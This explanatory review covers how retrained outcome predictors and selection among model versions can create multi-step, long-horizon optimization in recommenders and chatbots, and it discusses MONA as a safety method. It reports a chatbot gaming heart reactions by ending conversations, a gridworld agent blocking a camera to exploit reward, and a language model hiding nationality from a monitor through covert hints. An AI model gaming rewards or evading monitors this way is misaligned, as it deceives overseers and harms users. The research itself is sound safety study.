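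Developers must also be able to connect outcomes to the actions that caused them. Suppose that many users come back without logging in, and the service records them as new people. A nudge then appears to have lost a session and gained nothing. A nudge can also appear more effective than it is if staff choose whom to nudge by signs of enthusiasm that the log leaves out. The predictor then attributes the effect of the enthusiasm to the nudge, and refitting repeats the mistake for as long as staff choose in the same way. Even with perfect records, the effect of one action can be too small to distinguish from noise, as the Spotify researchers found.

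Finally, the bound assumes that one policy makes all the later decisions, so the policy has to stay the same until its outcomes are complete. With weekly updates, many versions of the policy contribute to each 90-day outcome, and the bound no longer applies.

Updating the policy while outcomes are still coming in doesn't necessarily shorten the plan. Suppose that π₁ replaces the reference policy early enough to nudge a share q of the users who are on their way to stage 2. A nudge at stage 1 then scores 9 + 9q, which beats serving when q exceeds one ninth. The next policy would learn to nudge at stage 1 without waiting for a full round under π₁. But if a bad release stops nudging at stage 2 for a month, that month's outcomes lower the score for nudging at stage 1, and the next policy may stop nudging there. Frequent updates therefore make the planning horizon hard to predict, and it may be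 longer or shorter than the number of refits suggests.

### Chatbots that learn to negotiate

Jiang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, built the loop for chatbots and tested it in simulation. A state is the conversation so far, an action is one complete reply, and the outcome is the result of the whole conversation. In each round, they deployed the current model, recorded its conversations, and fitted a predictor to the eventual results. They then trained the model on single replies, with the predictor's score as the reward. The training method, GRPO, generates several replies to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. It never generates the rest of the conversation, so companies can use the ordinary tools for training a chatbot one reply at a time.

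The researchers extend the policy improvement theorem to models that choose their replies partly at random. They chose not to train a predictor of the best possible outcome on the first batch of data, because that requires repeated improvement steps, which can quickly push the model towards replies unlike any in the data.

The tests covered six negotiation games, including haggling over a second-hand item and agreeing on a job offer. The small language model Qwen-2.5-7B played both sides, but only one side learned. Each of the four rounds produced 400 conversations. For comparison, the researchers trained a model with GRPO, crediting each reply only with its immediate reward.

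On new scenarios, the model from the loop did better than this myopic model in five of the six games. In a game about dividing a set of objects, it scored 0.70, compared with 0.58 for the myopic model and 0.52 before training. In a negotiation between two project partners, the scores were 0.65, 0.55 and 0.48, in the same order. The two trained models scored almost the same in the haggling game, at 0.55 and 0.54. In the sixth game, where two campers divide supplies, the myopic model scored slightly higher.

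The trained models' behaviour is more informative than their scores. In four of the games, they learned to ask about the other side's priorities and to propose a complete deal earlier. Asking about priorities helps only if the model uses the answer later, so the question's score depends on how well the policy handles the following turns. In two of the games, the models also learned to make concessions on issues worth little to them in return for gains on more important ones.

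Performance improved over several rounds in most of the games, as the theory predicts. However, none of the methods in the comparison kept training on the first predictor without refitting it, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of refitting. Some of the advantage over the myopic model would have come from the first predictor alone. In two games, the two sides reached agreement more than 95% of the time after a single round, so later rounds had little room for improvement. The simulated opponents also never changed, whereas real customers might learn to recognize a chatbot's tactics.

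### YouTube's recommender

YouTube tried a predictor of long-term engagement on real users in an experiment that Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, describe. The home page shows several videos at once, which makes the number of possible actions enormous. Their method, SlateQ, assumes that a user picks at most one video at a time, and that what happens next depends only on the video picked. The value of a whole page is then a simple sum:

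value of the page = sum over its videos of (chance that the user picks it × long-term value if picked)

The predictor only has to learn the long-term value of individual videos. It learns from pairs of consecutive visits to the home page, by moving the estimate for a video towards

engagement now + γ × estimated value of the page shown on the next visit

This is a version of SARSA, so a refit can use yesterday's visits.

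Ie and colleagues describe a loop in which YouTube trains a model on recent logs, uses it to rank videos, and logs the responses to train the next model. They call this a form of generalized policy iteration, a textbook term for any mixture of estimating a policy's value and improving the policy. Each trained model estimates the value of the policy that produced the latest batch of data, and ranking by its scores is an improvement step. They write that repeating the process with enough exploration leads to the optimal Q-function.

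The live test ran for three weeks on a small share of YouTube's users. The control group had the production recommender, which engineers had carefully tuned for immediate engagement. The new recommender used the same neural network, inputs and other predictions that enter a video's score, and replaced only the estimate of immediate engagement with the long-term one. The comparison therefore comes close to isolating the effect of a longer horizon.

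Users with the new recommender spent more time per session, and the difference was consistent and statistically significant. Ie and colleagues show the size of the gain only in a chart. The extra engagement came mainly from videos near the top of the page, and the first three positions accounted for about 95% of all engagement.

The test may not have included more than one improvement step. Ie and colleagues describe it as a one-step improvement, and they don't say how often they retrained the predictor during the three weeks or whose visits they retrained it on. If the data came from all users, retraining would mostly have re-estimated the value of the old policy, as it probably did in Meta's auction test.

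Their simulations suggest that further steps would not always add much. With the same method of filling the page, average engagement per user was 166.3 with myopic recommendations, 172.1 after a one-step improvement and 172.9 with Q-learning, which estimates the best achievable value directly. In this simulation, recommending better content makes people stay longer whatever the system recommends next, so one step captures most of the benefit. The three-stage example is different because its first nudge is worthless unless two more follow, and refitting matters most in such cases.

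### Chatbots that companies retrain on user feedback

Two recent reports from Meta describe parts of the loop in chatbots with real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025) trained Meta AI, the company's general assistant, to earn heart reactions, which users give to only about one message in a thousand. The researchers fitted a model that predicted the chance of a heart to a million messages, a tenth of them with hearts, and used its prediction as a reward alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

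They then compared three versions of the assistant on real users, with at least a million prompts each. A low weight on the heart predictor raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a higher weight raised it by 28%. The version with the higher weight also said "bye" in 2.8% of its messages, up from 0.7%, and sometimes tried to end conversations for no reason. People often leave a heart on a closing message, so the predictor had learned to score farewells highly.

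Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlate with retention. New users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of being active one to two weeks later. This doesn't mean that training for hearts would increase retention. The researchers caution that very long-term signals such as retention are much harder to model. They report logging reactions, fitting the predictor, training the assistant and testing the result, but not refitting the predictor on reactions to the new assistant.

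*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes that further step in its account of 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After deploying a version, the team collected conversations with it and had annotators choose the more engaging of two replies. The team added these choices to the reward model's training data and trained the next version on the updated reward.

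A reward model trained on data up to November 2024 agreed with 55% of the choices annotators made in the December batch while chatting with the characters in real time, barely better than chance. After the team refitted it with that batch included, agreement rose to 67%. In an A/B test of the chatbot itself, a model trained on prompts from the latest version's conversations got 10.6% more engagement per active user than one trained on prompts from older versions.

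After the public launch, seven of eight new versions raised engagement in week-long tests. The exception, version 12, reduced engagement per active user by 2.9%. Predictors of user behaviour, such as whether someone would write again within ten minutes, had been a secondary reward. Nie and colleagues concluded that these predictors were too easy to exploit in RL and afterwards used them only to help select examples for fine-tuning.

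Neither system's reward can produce a multi-turn plan the way the three-stage example does. Users usually give a heart, or decide to write again, before the chatbot's next reply. The expected outcome therefore doesn't depend on which policy writes the later replies, so a refit has no improvement in those replies to account for. Refitting can correct the predictor's errors and adapt it to new kinds of conversation, but the horizon stays at one reply. The annotators' choices have the same limit unless the annotators judge where a reply is likely to lead.

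The week-long tests measure the effects of a new version's habits over many conversations, because that version writes every reply during the test. When a company keeps the versions and training methods that do best, it selects for habits that work well over the week, even though the reward for each reply doesn't measure those longer-term effects. With only eight public versions, this selection is much weaker optimization than RL, but it would become stronger if the company tested many more candidates.

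| Report | What the reward predicts | Refitting on the new policy's data | Test of the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ie and colleagues | Engagement over later visits | Part of the method, but no details for the live test | Three weeks on YouTube |
| Jiang and colleagues | The result of a whole negotiation | In each of four rounds | Simulated opponents only |
| Han and colleagues | A heart on one message | Not reported | A/B test on Meta AI |
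| Nie and colleagues | Mainly which reply annotators prefer | Annotators' choices, batch by batch | Week-long A/B tests on Meta's apps |

None of the four reports documents repeatedly refitting a long-term predictor on outcomes that each new policy produced among real users. But what they describe is close to this, and three of them come from the same company. Jiang and colleagues describe how a firm could run their loop as a series of A/B tests, each measuring purchases under one policy and supplying the data for the next. Han and colleagues suggest retention as a signal to try in future work.

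## Does retraining steer outcomes when nothing optimizes the prediction?

Retraining a predictor can change outcomes even if no part of the system tries to raise them. A prediction affects how a company treats people, the treatment affects what they do, and the next predictor learns from the result. In a second kind of loop, developers also retrain a policy to earn high predictions. Both loops refit a predictor on data the system influenced, but only the one with the policy searches for actions that raise the predicted outcome.

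*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank that charges a higher interest rate when its model predicts that an applicant is likely to default. The higher rate makes default more likely, so a model trained on the results will rate similar applicants as even riskier. The bank doesn't want more defaults, and the training only reduces the model's errors.

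The loop also occurs only if the predictions affect someone. In the three-stage example, suppose the developers refit the predictor every month but keep using the reference policy. Ten years later, a nudge at stage 1 will still score 9, because the policy never uses the scores.

### Stable and optimal predictors

Perdomo and colleagues describe the influence of a model on its data with a distribution map, D. If θ stands for the model's parameters, D(θ) is the distribution of data that arises once the company deploys that model. In ordinary machine learning D is the same for every θ. Write Error(θ, D(φ)) for the average error of model θ on data from the time when model φ was in use. Retraining in its purest form, which they call repeated risk minimization, is then

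next model = the θ with the lowest Error(θ, D(current model))

A performatively stable model is one that this step leaves unchanged. A performatively optimal model has the lowest error after its own deployment:

stable: Error(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Error(θ′, D(θ)) for every other model θ′

optimal: Error(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Error(θ′, D(θ′)) for every other model θ′

"Optimal" refers only to the accuracy of the predictions, so a performatively optimal predictor of retention may not be the one that results in the highest retention.

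Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, an example adapted here to users of a service. Suppose the service has two equally large groups of users. If it forecast a 50% chance of staying for everyone, 70% of group A and 30% of group B would stay. Staff pay more attention to users with high forecasts, so each 10 points of forecast above 50% raises the real chance of staying by 2 points, and each 10 points below lowers it by 2.

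If the first model forecasts that 70% of group A will stay, 74% do. The next model forecasts 74%, and 74.8% stay. The forecasts approach 75%, where the forecast and the result agree. For group B, they fall towards 25% in the same way. Retraining drives the groups further apart, but the share of all users who stay is 50% under every model.

The stable model has an average squared error of 0.1875. A model that forecasts 83.3% for group A and 16.7% for group B has a lower error once deployed, 0.1833. Its forecasts are too extreme, since only 76.7% of group A stay, but they make users' behaviour more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the extremeness adds. Retraining never produces this model, because its error on data from the stable model is 0.1944, higher than the stable model's own.

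The 2023 survey *Performative Prediction*, by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, splits the change in error into learning and steering. Learning is the change on the current data, and steering is the further change from moving the data. For the extreme forecasts, learning makes the error 0.0069 worse and steering makes it 0.0111 better. Repeated risk minimization chooses each model based only on learning, though its models still move the data, as the drift from 70% to 75% shows.

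A company can check whether a model is stable by deploying it, collecting data, refitting, and seeing whether the error falls. It can't check whether the model is optimal this way, because data collected under one model generally don't show how users would behave under another. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, since the data at a stable point never contradict the model.

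### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated risk minimization converges to a single stable model if

sensitivity < strong convexity ÷ smoothness

Sensitivity is the most that the data can shift for a given change in the model's parameters. Strong convexity measures how sharply the error rises as the parameters move away from their best values, so a high value holds the model in place. Smoothness is a bound on how much the slope of the error changes when the data or the parameters change. A low number here means that shifted data pull less on the model. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most

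sensitivity × smoothness ÷ strong convexity

If this factor is 0.5, less than 0.1% of the original distance remains after ten rounds.

Under the same condition, if the error also changes only gradually with the data, the distance between stable and optimal models is at most proportional to the sensitivity. A stable model is therefore nearly optimal when predictions have only a weak effect on people.

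Without the condition, retraining may never settle. Suppose a service makes an offer to any user whose forecast chance of staying is below 50%, and every user stays if given the offer and leaves otherwise. A forecast of 100% means no offer, so the user leaves and the refit model forecasts 0%. That forecast triggers the offer, the user stays, and the next forecast returns to 100%. This is a version of a counterexample by Perdomo and colleagues in which no stable model exists. Such cut-offs are common. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, mention doctors who treat every patient whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold.

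### Watch time that depends on its own forecast

What happens when the model's influence is strong is the subject of Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. In his example, a platform predicts how long visitors will watch each video and displays videos with high predictions more prominently. Real watch time then has a part that doesn't depend on the model, such as the quality of the video, which he calls the stable signal. The other part is proportional to the current prediction. A model that minimizes squared error predicts the average, so each refit gives

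next prediction = signal + b × current prediction

where b is the strength of the feedback. Set the signal to 1 and start from a prediction of 0. With b = 0.5, the predictions run 1, 1.5, 1.75 and approach 2, or twice the signal. At that point the prediction is correct, because real watch time is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. But it was only 1 when the process began. The predictor has become accurate about a situation that it helped to create, and watch time has doubled although every refit only reduced errors.

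The direction of the change depends on how people respond. Traffic forecasts tend to make themselves wrong, since drivers move to the road where light traffic is forecast. With b = −0.5, the predictions are 1, 0.5, 0.75 and so on, approaching two thirds, so the same procedure lowers the outcome. Training a policy to maximize the outcome would never favor that change, which makes it a good way to distinguish steering by retraining from optimization.

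With b = 1.5, the predictions run 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.1 and keep growing. The stable point is −2, which is meaningless for watch time, and retraining moves away from it. Hardt's remedy penalizes large predictions during training, which divides the right-hand side of the update by 1 + δ, where δ is the strength of the penalty. The predictions then converge if b lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. With δ = 1, they run 0.5, 0.88, 1.16 and approach 2, which is half of the real watch time they lead to, 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4.

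This may not matter for ranking videos, because only the order counts. If b is the same for every video, the final predictions are all the same multiple of the signal, so the best video comes first. Hardt also shows that rescaling the whole predictor to a fixed size after each refit recovers this order for any positive b. In his example, clicks are 90% due to display ranking and 10% due to quality, and retraining still eventually settles on quality.

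But it may take a long time. With those proportions, his bound on the error shrinks by a tenth each round, so a tenfold reduction takes 22 rounds. If each refit waits for a 90-day outcome, 22 rounds take more than five years.

The videos can also end up in the wrong order if feedback is stronger for some than for others. Suppose video A has a signal of 1 and a b of 0.5, while video B has a signal of 0.6 and a b of 0.8, perhaps because it benefits more from a prominent position. Without a penalty, A's prediction approaches 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2 and B's approaches 0.6 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 3. People end up watching the worse video for longer, and both predictions are accurate. Hardt's equations allow for this case, but he has no data from a real platform on how much b varies.

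A company could estimate b from its own refits. In the first series above, the predictions rose by 0.5 and then by 0.25, and b is the second change divided by the first, or 0.5. In theory, three consecutive predictors are enough if the signal and the feedback stay the same across them.

### An outer loop that selects among learners

Choosing among trained systems can favour long-term effects that the training ignores, as with the versions of Meta's AI characters. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with two very simple environments, which they call unit tests. In each, a learner can do better later by changing its own future data, but doing so makes it perform worse now. If the learner behaves as though it had no incentive to change its data, they call the incentive hidden.

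In one test, a learner forecasts two random numbers that are both zero on average, so the most accurate forecast for each is zero. But if it forecasts above 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable on the next step. The learner passes if it keeps forecasting zero.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
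|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always defects therefore averages −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Krueger and colleagues trained the agent only on its immediate reward, so it should defect, and it passes the test if it does.

With ordinary training, learners almost always passed both tests. Population-based training trains many learners in parallel and at intervals replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. It also randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Large populations trained this way often failed, even though each learner's training was still myopic and selection used only the result on the last step of each interval. Failures were more common with larger populations, which are more likely to contain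 an exceptional learner, and with shorter intervals, which make selection more frequent.

Part of the explanation is that selection covers a longer period than training does. Agents cooperated when an outer loop maximized total reward over several steps, but not when it covered a single step. Population-based training produced some cooperation even with one-step intervals. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so cooperators tend to have higher rewards when selection happens, and selection favors them even though an earlier action earned the reward.

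The same confusion can arise without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues used Q-learning to train 30 agents on the immediate reward alone, with one action in ten chosen at random. Each agent estimated the value of an action by averaging over its whole history. Most of its defections came from periods when it was mostly defecting, so they earned −0.5, while most of its cooperation followed earlier cooperation and earned 0. In 10 of the 30 runs, the agent kept cooperating most of the time. This required starting the agent in a state of cooperation with one invented memory of a bad defection. From an ordinary start, every agent learned to defect.

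These agents illustrate a risk for refit predictors that can't observe everything that matters. If the input leaves out the user's recent history, the predictor may attribute the effects of last week's action to today's.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner sacrifices reward to improve its environment, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit, so selection no longer favours the sacrifice. This worked in both unit tests, although cooperation still reached 20% in some cases with ten learners and one-step intervals. All the Q-learning agents passed.

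A simulation of news recommendation gave a less encouraging result. The simulation had ten types of user and ten types of article. Each article that a recommender put at the top increased the user's interest in that type, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Twenty recommenders learned to predict which article a user would click on, with or without selection for accuracy every ten steps.

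The users changed even without selection, as one would expect from the feedback alone. With selection, accuracy rose sooner, the mix of users and their interests changed faster, and interests changed more in total. At equal accuracy, selection increased the changes only for recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, and reduced them for less accurate ones. Context swapping did not help. Krueger and colleagues think it was unsuitable because the copies of the environment diverged, so what worked in one no longer worked in another.

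The simulation assumes how articles affect users, so it can't show how large those effects are on a real site. It is useful because it compares the same recommenders with and without selection of winners, which separates the drift caused by feedback from the additional drift caused by selection.

### Keeping the version that retains the most users

A product team runs an outer loop of this kind when it tests several versions and keeps the one with the best retention. Each version in an A/B test has its own users, so the test measures each version on behaviour it helped to shape. In performative prediction terms, the team evaluates each version θ on D(θ), the data distribution that version produces, so the comparison includes the effects of steering. Retraining instead compares models on the same data.

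In the three-stage example, suppose all users start at stage 0 and the predictor is frozen, so training never favours the full plan. But versions also differ by accident, through their random seeds, instructions or training data. A long A/B test would give these results:

| What the version does | Sessions per user |
|---|---|
| Serves at stage 0 | 10 |
| Nudges at stage 0, then serves | 9 |
| Nudges at stages 0 and 1, then serves | 8 |
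| Nudges at all three stages | 17 |

If a candidate nudges at all three stages, the team will keep it, even though nobody has refit the predictor. The frozen predictor would have rejected the candidate's first action.

Selection needs the whole plan to appear in one candidate, because versions with only the first part do worse than the deployed version and the team discards them. Refitting can build the plan one step at a time. If every candidate had an even chance of nudging at each stage, about one in eight would carry out the full plan, but real versions probably differ much less, and in more dimensions. Choosing the best of eight also provides at most three bits of information, enough to determine three yes-or-no habits if the test has no noise.

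Selection has a stronger effect when it is repeated. Population-based training copies the winner's parameters, and a company does much the same if it trains its next version from the winner of the last test. The next candidates then inherit the habits that raised retention, with some variation. A test of 90-day retention can reward habits that take a month to affect retention, which a one-week test can't do.

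A team could imitate context swapping by assigning each user to a different version every day. No version would then benefit much from its own lasting effects on users, but the team could no longer tell which version retained them, which is what the test was for.

### Users who adapt to the policy

The three-stage example assumes that users respond to a nudge in the same way whichever policy the service runs. In practice, their habits and expectations may change with the policy. Performative reinforcement learning allows for this by letting both the rewards and the movement between states depend on the policy in use. A policy is performatively stable if it is optimal in the environment it creates.

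Consider a hypothetical chatbot that can give either quick answers or lessons. If it gives quick answers, it attracts users who value a quick answer at 5 and a lesson at 3. If it gives lessons, its users come to expect more, and they value a quick answer at 6 and a lesson at 8. Both policies are stable, so a company that starts with quick answers will retrain on its data, find that quick answers are best, and never learn that lessons would have been worth more.

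*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also criticizes earlier work in the field for using repeated retraining to look for stable policies, which are generally suboptimal. It tries to reach the optimal policy instead.

Users also take time to adapt. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024) let each new environment depend on the previous one as well as on the policy. They prove that repeated retraining converges if both influences are weak enough and the training penalizes policies that concentrate on a few states and actions. The penalty their proof requires grows with the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes it 10,000 times larger. The guarantee is least useful for long horizons, because such a heavy penalty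 leaves little room to pursue reward.

### How hard stable points are to find

Strong feedback seems to make stability difficult to reach by any method. Convergence is guaranteed when sensitivity × smoothness ÷ strong convexity is below 1. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) show that just above this threshold, finding an approximately stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem with no known efficient algorithm. This is true even with squared error and data that shift linearly with the model. They also prove that any method that works by retraining needs exponentially many rounds in the worst case.

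Hardt's watch-time model avoids this difficulty because its feedback has a very simple form and his penalty changes where retraining settles. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that a stronger penalty can also remove the stable points worth finding.

Another way out is to use several models at random. Farina and Perdomo prove that a suitable mixture is always stable on average, however strongly the models affect people, provided that the error is a convex function of the parameters. Their algorithm needs a number of deployments roughly proportional to

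number of parameters × log(1/tolerance)

and they show that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case when the tolerance is small. For 100 parameters and a tolerance of 0.001, this is about 700 deployments, ignoring constant factors. At three deployments a month, it would take almost 20 years. If feedback is weak enough to meet the threshold, a company can average the models in a slightly stricter kind of mixture, which the algorithm also provides, and get a single stable model.

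Mixtures guarantee less once actions affect later states. In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2026) calls a mixture globally stable if no other policy would do better, on average, in the environments that the mixture creates. A mixture is locally stable if, in the states that the deployed policies visit, different actions would not help when the same policies continue afterwards. Mandal proves that an algorithm can always reach local stability, but gives an example in which no mixture is even close to global stability.

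The three-stage example shows how weak local stability is. If all users start at stage 0, a policy that always serves is locally stable, because a single nudge followed by serving loses a session. But three nudges would bring 7 more sessions, so the policy is not globally stable. A company can therefore find no improvement in its data even though a much better long plan exists.

### What refitting contributes

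In the three-stage example, we can add each part of the process separately. We again assume that all users start at stage 0 and that the logs contain enough random nudges to learn from.

| What the developers do | Sessions per user |
|---|---|
| Refit the predictor but keep the reference policy | 10 |
| Retrain the policy on a frozen predictor | 10 |
| Refit the predictor twice and retrain the policy each time | 17 |
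| Freeze the predictor and keep the best of several versions | 17 if one version has the full plan, otherwise 10 |

Refitting the predictor lets the plan grow longer, and the policy step supplies the preference for higher outcomes. Without that step, refitting can still change outcomes because people respond to predictions, but it can lower them as easily as raise them. Refitting therefore restores long-horizon optimization only when it alternates with the policy step, as in policy iteration. Selection can supply the same preference without refitting, so freezing the predictor doesn't limit planning if the team also keeps whichever version has the best long-term retention.

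In a deployed product, the policy step can be hard to recognize. A bank that charges more when it predicts default is not trying to cause defaults. But a platform that ranks videos from highest to lowest prediction is choosing actions by their predicted outcome, even if its engineers think of the system as a predictor and a sorting rule. If the prediction covers only the watch time of the current video, each refit improves a choice that ignores later visits. If it covers engagement over later visits, as in YouTube's experiment, ranking by it is a policy improvement step, and routine retraining is enough to start the next one.

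## Do multi-step exploits appear when the reward depends on real outcomes?

A long plan can be harmless, as when a music service introduces a listener to jazz over several weeks. The safety concern is multi-step exploits, which are undesired strategies that earn reward only because several actions work together. In small experiments, AI agents learned such strategies when the results of later steps influenced the reward for earlier ones. In one of these experiments, this happened even though training was myopic.

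### Why MONA excludes observed outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues presented MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. The approval is an overseer's forward-looking judgment of each action. The overseer can be a person, a hand-written rule or another AI model.

In a post about the paper, Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two ways training can produce foresight. Ordinary RL reinforces an action because of the rewards that followed it, whether or not anyone understands the connection, while MONA reinforces an action only if the overseer expects it to help. Under MONA, an agent therefore gains nothing by preparing an exploit whose purpose the overseer can't see. This holds even if the overseer doesn't recognize the preparation as harmful, as long as it looks useless.

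This protection depends on the overseer judging each step before seeing its result. Suppose an odd first step makes a later exploit possible. An overseer who judges the step beforehand sees no use in it, but one who waits for the result sees a high score and credits the step for it. Training then reinforces a strategy that nobody understood. The rule against using observed consequences exists for this reason, and Farquhar and colleagues explicitly extend it to single-step rewards that developers have reverse-engineered from outcomes.

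Even a frozen outcome predictor is a reward of that kind, and nobody has judged whether the actions with the highest scores make sense.

The post allowed overseers to consult a prediction market, in which people bet on what will happen. Under the researchers' later, stricter rule, an overseer may not look up the future in a highly accurate simulator and then approve whatever leads to a good-looking result. A perfect forecast contains the same information as the outcome, including whether any exploit succeeds. Similarly, the more accurate a predictor of retention becomes, the more reliably it gives high scores to manipulative actions that raise retention.

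MONA gives up good strategies that no overseer would have foreseen. The Go program AlphaGo once played a move against Lee Sedol that top players took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant, and Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would struggle to learn such a move. MONA also leaves a large gap because it does nothing about exploits that take a single action, such as telling users what they want to hear. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of the time, but they see it as a possible method for much more capable ones.

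### Two boxes and a camera

Camera Dropbox is a gridworld, a simulated board on which an agent moves one square at a time. In most of their tests, Farquhar and colleagues used a 4×4 board with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent is supposed to push one box into the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole.

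Each box earns 1 point and each move subtracts 0.01. The second box therefore offsets the penalty for 100 extra moves, twice as many as an episode allows. Blocking the camera earns nothing by itself, so it increases the total reward only if the agent then pushes in both boxes.

To provide the approval, the researchers calculated how much each position is worth to a policy that pushes in exactly one box. They then worked out what an agent would do with optimization horizons ranging from one move, which is MONA, to the whole episode, which is ordinary RL.

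With accurate approval and a horizon of one move, the agent did the task as intended. The exploit became more common as the horizon grew. When the approval contained random errors, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with large errors, the agent performed well without the exploit at some intermediate horizon. With no approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon to do the task, but it avoided the exploit better than with very noisy approval, so a bad forecast can be less safe than no forecast.

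In another experiment, training started from an agent that always blocked the camera. MONA removed the habit in about as many steps as it took to teach the intended behaviour from scratch. This suggests that MONA changes which behaviour is rewarded, and doesn't merely keep the agent from discovering the exploit.

In another version, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera. When it needed more boxes, the exploit appeared only at longer horizons. Developers could use this to choose a safe horizon if they knew how complicated the simplest exploit was, but they usually won't know that.

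The horizon test is also relevant to refitting, although the researchers did not design it for that purpose. An agent with a horizon of M moves optimizes M decisions and relies on the approval for the rest, while k refits guarantee a result at least as good as optimizing k + 1 decisions. If the approval is the value under a reference policy, a horizon of one move corresponds to a frozen predictor, two moves to one refit, and so on. On this reading, the gridworld results suggest that an exploit that is not possible with a frozen predictor could become possible after enough refits.

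The comparison is loose. The approval was based on a score that subtracts a point for the second box, while a refit predictor would learn from the agent's actual score, which adds a point for it. Refitting can also allow planning further ahead than the minimum. Both differences would make the exploit appear sooner. But the researchers calculated these policies with full knowledge of the board, whereas a predictor could learn the value of a blocked camera only from records in which some agent had blocked it.

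### Real results from a frozen decision-maker

In Farquhar and colleagues' loan task, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, acts twice. It first summarizes a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then accepts or rejects the application from the summary alone. Another language model monitors the summary and deducts points if it refers to nationality.

The applications are generated so that nationality always matches the decision that earns the reward, while the applicant's income and expenses match it only 70% of the time. That decision earns 1 point and any other loses 1. A model that ignores nationality can therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points per application.

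Ordinary RL, which credits the summary with the result of the decision that follows, produced a model that scored well above 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, its score fell sharply, so it was using nationality. MONA reached about 0.4 with the same rewards, and changing the nationality made no difference. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned points. Ordinary RL still led to a hidden exploit, which suggests that the reward for the decision was the cause.

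They then tried what they call grounded approval. The model wrote a summary, a decision-maker read it and accepted or rejected the application, and the score for that decision became the approval for the summary. Although training was still myopic and the decision-maker was frozen, the model quickly learned to pass nationality on to the decision-maker without openly mentioning it.

It is easy to take this as evidence against frozen predictors, but grounded approval freezes a different part of the system.

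| Arrangement | Who makes the later decisions | Where the score for a new action comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen predictor | The reference policy, in old records | Old outcomes of similar actions |
| Grounded approval | A frozen decision-maker | The real result of that same action |
| Refit predictor | The policy deployed in the latest round | Outcomes of that policy's actions |

Suppose that an honest summary leads the frozen decision-maker to the rewarded answer 70% of the time, for an average reward of 0.4, and that a summary with a hidden hint does so 90% of the time, for an average reward of 0.8. Under grounded approval, the hint gets a higher average reward from the first time the model tries it. A frozen predictor fitted only to honest summaries has no evidence about hints, and might well score summaries that contain them at about 0.4 too. But if some of the old summaries contained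 hints by accident, and the predictor can detect them, it will also learn to score such summaries at 0.8. A frozen predictor may therefore fail to reward an exploit simply because the data it was fitted to had no examples of it.

Grounded approval optimizes only one decision, so the result is consistent with the limit on a single policy improvement step. The frozen decision-maker already responded to hints before training, and the model only had to learn to supply them. In the three-stage example, by contrast, the reference policy almost never follows a first nudge with two more. A single improvement step is limited by the number of new decisions an exploit requires, and an exploit with many steps may require only one new decision.

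For a chatbot company, the frozen part could be another AI system, a set of routine procedures, or the users, if their habits stay the same. A reply that sets off a predictable and profitable reaction later can then earn a high score without further change to the chatbot.

This was arguably a single-step exploit, since the model learned only one of the two steps. Farquhar and colleagues studied a similar question for ordinary RL. At several points in training, they gave the model's summaries to a frozen decision-maker and compared its score with the model's own. Early on, the frozen decision-maker did nearly as well, so the exploit required little coordination between the two steps. Later, the model did much better, which suggests that the model had learned to read its own hints.

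Refitting could go through the same two stages. A first round would exploit decisions as they are, and later rounds would adapt the summaries and the decisions to each other. But the experiment used ordinary RL to train both steps together, so it doesn't show how many refits this would take.

### From an overseer's judgment to ordinary RL

Approval can depend on outcomes to different degrees. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct it, ordered roughly from safest to least safe.

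| Source of the approval | What earns approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer's own plan | An action that would help the overseer finish the task | Rules out plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| The overseer's forecast for the agent | An action that seems useful if the agent continues | The overseer can misjudge a single action |
| A stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | An action that the forecaster rates highly | The forecaster may foresee an exploit's success without saying that it is an exploit |
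| Results when the overseer finishes the task | An action followed by a good result | The agent can steer the overseer into completing an exploit |
| Simulated results when the agent finishes the task | An action that works in the simulator | Any exploit that works in the simulator earns approval |
| Real results when the agent finishes the task | An action that works in reality | It is the same as ordinary RL |

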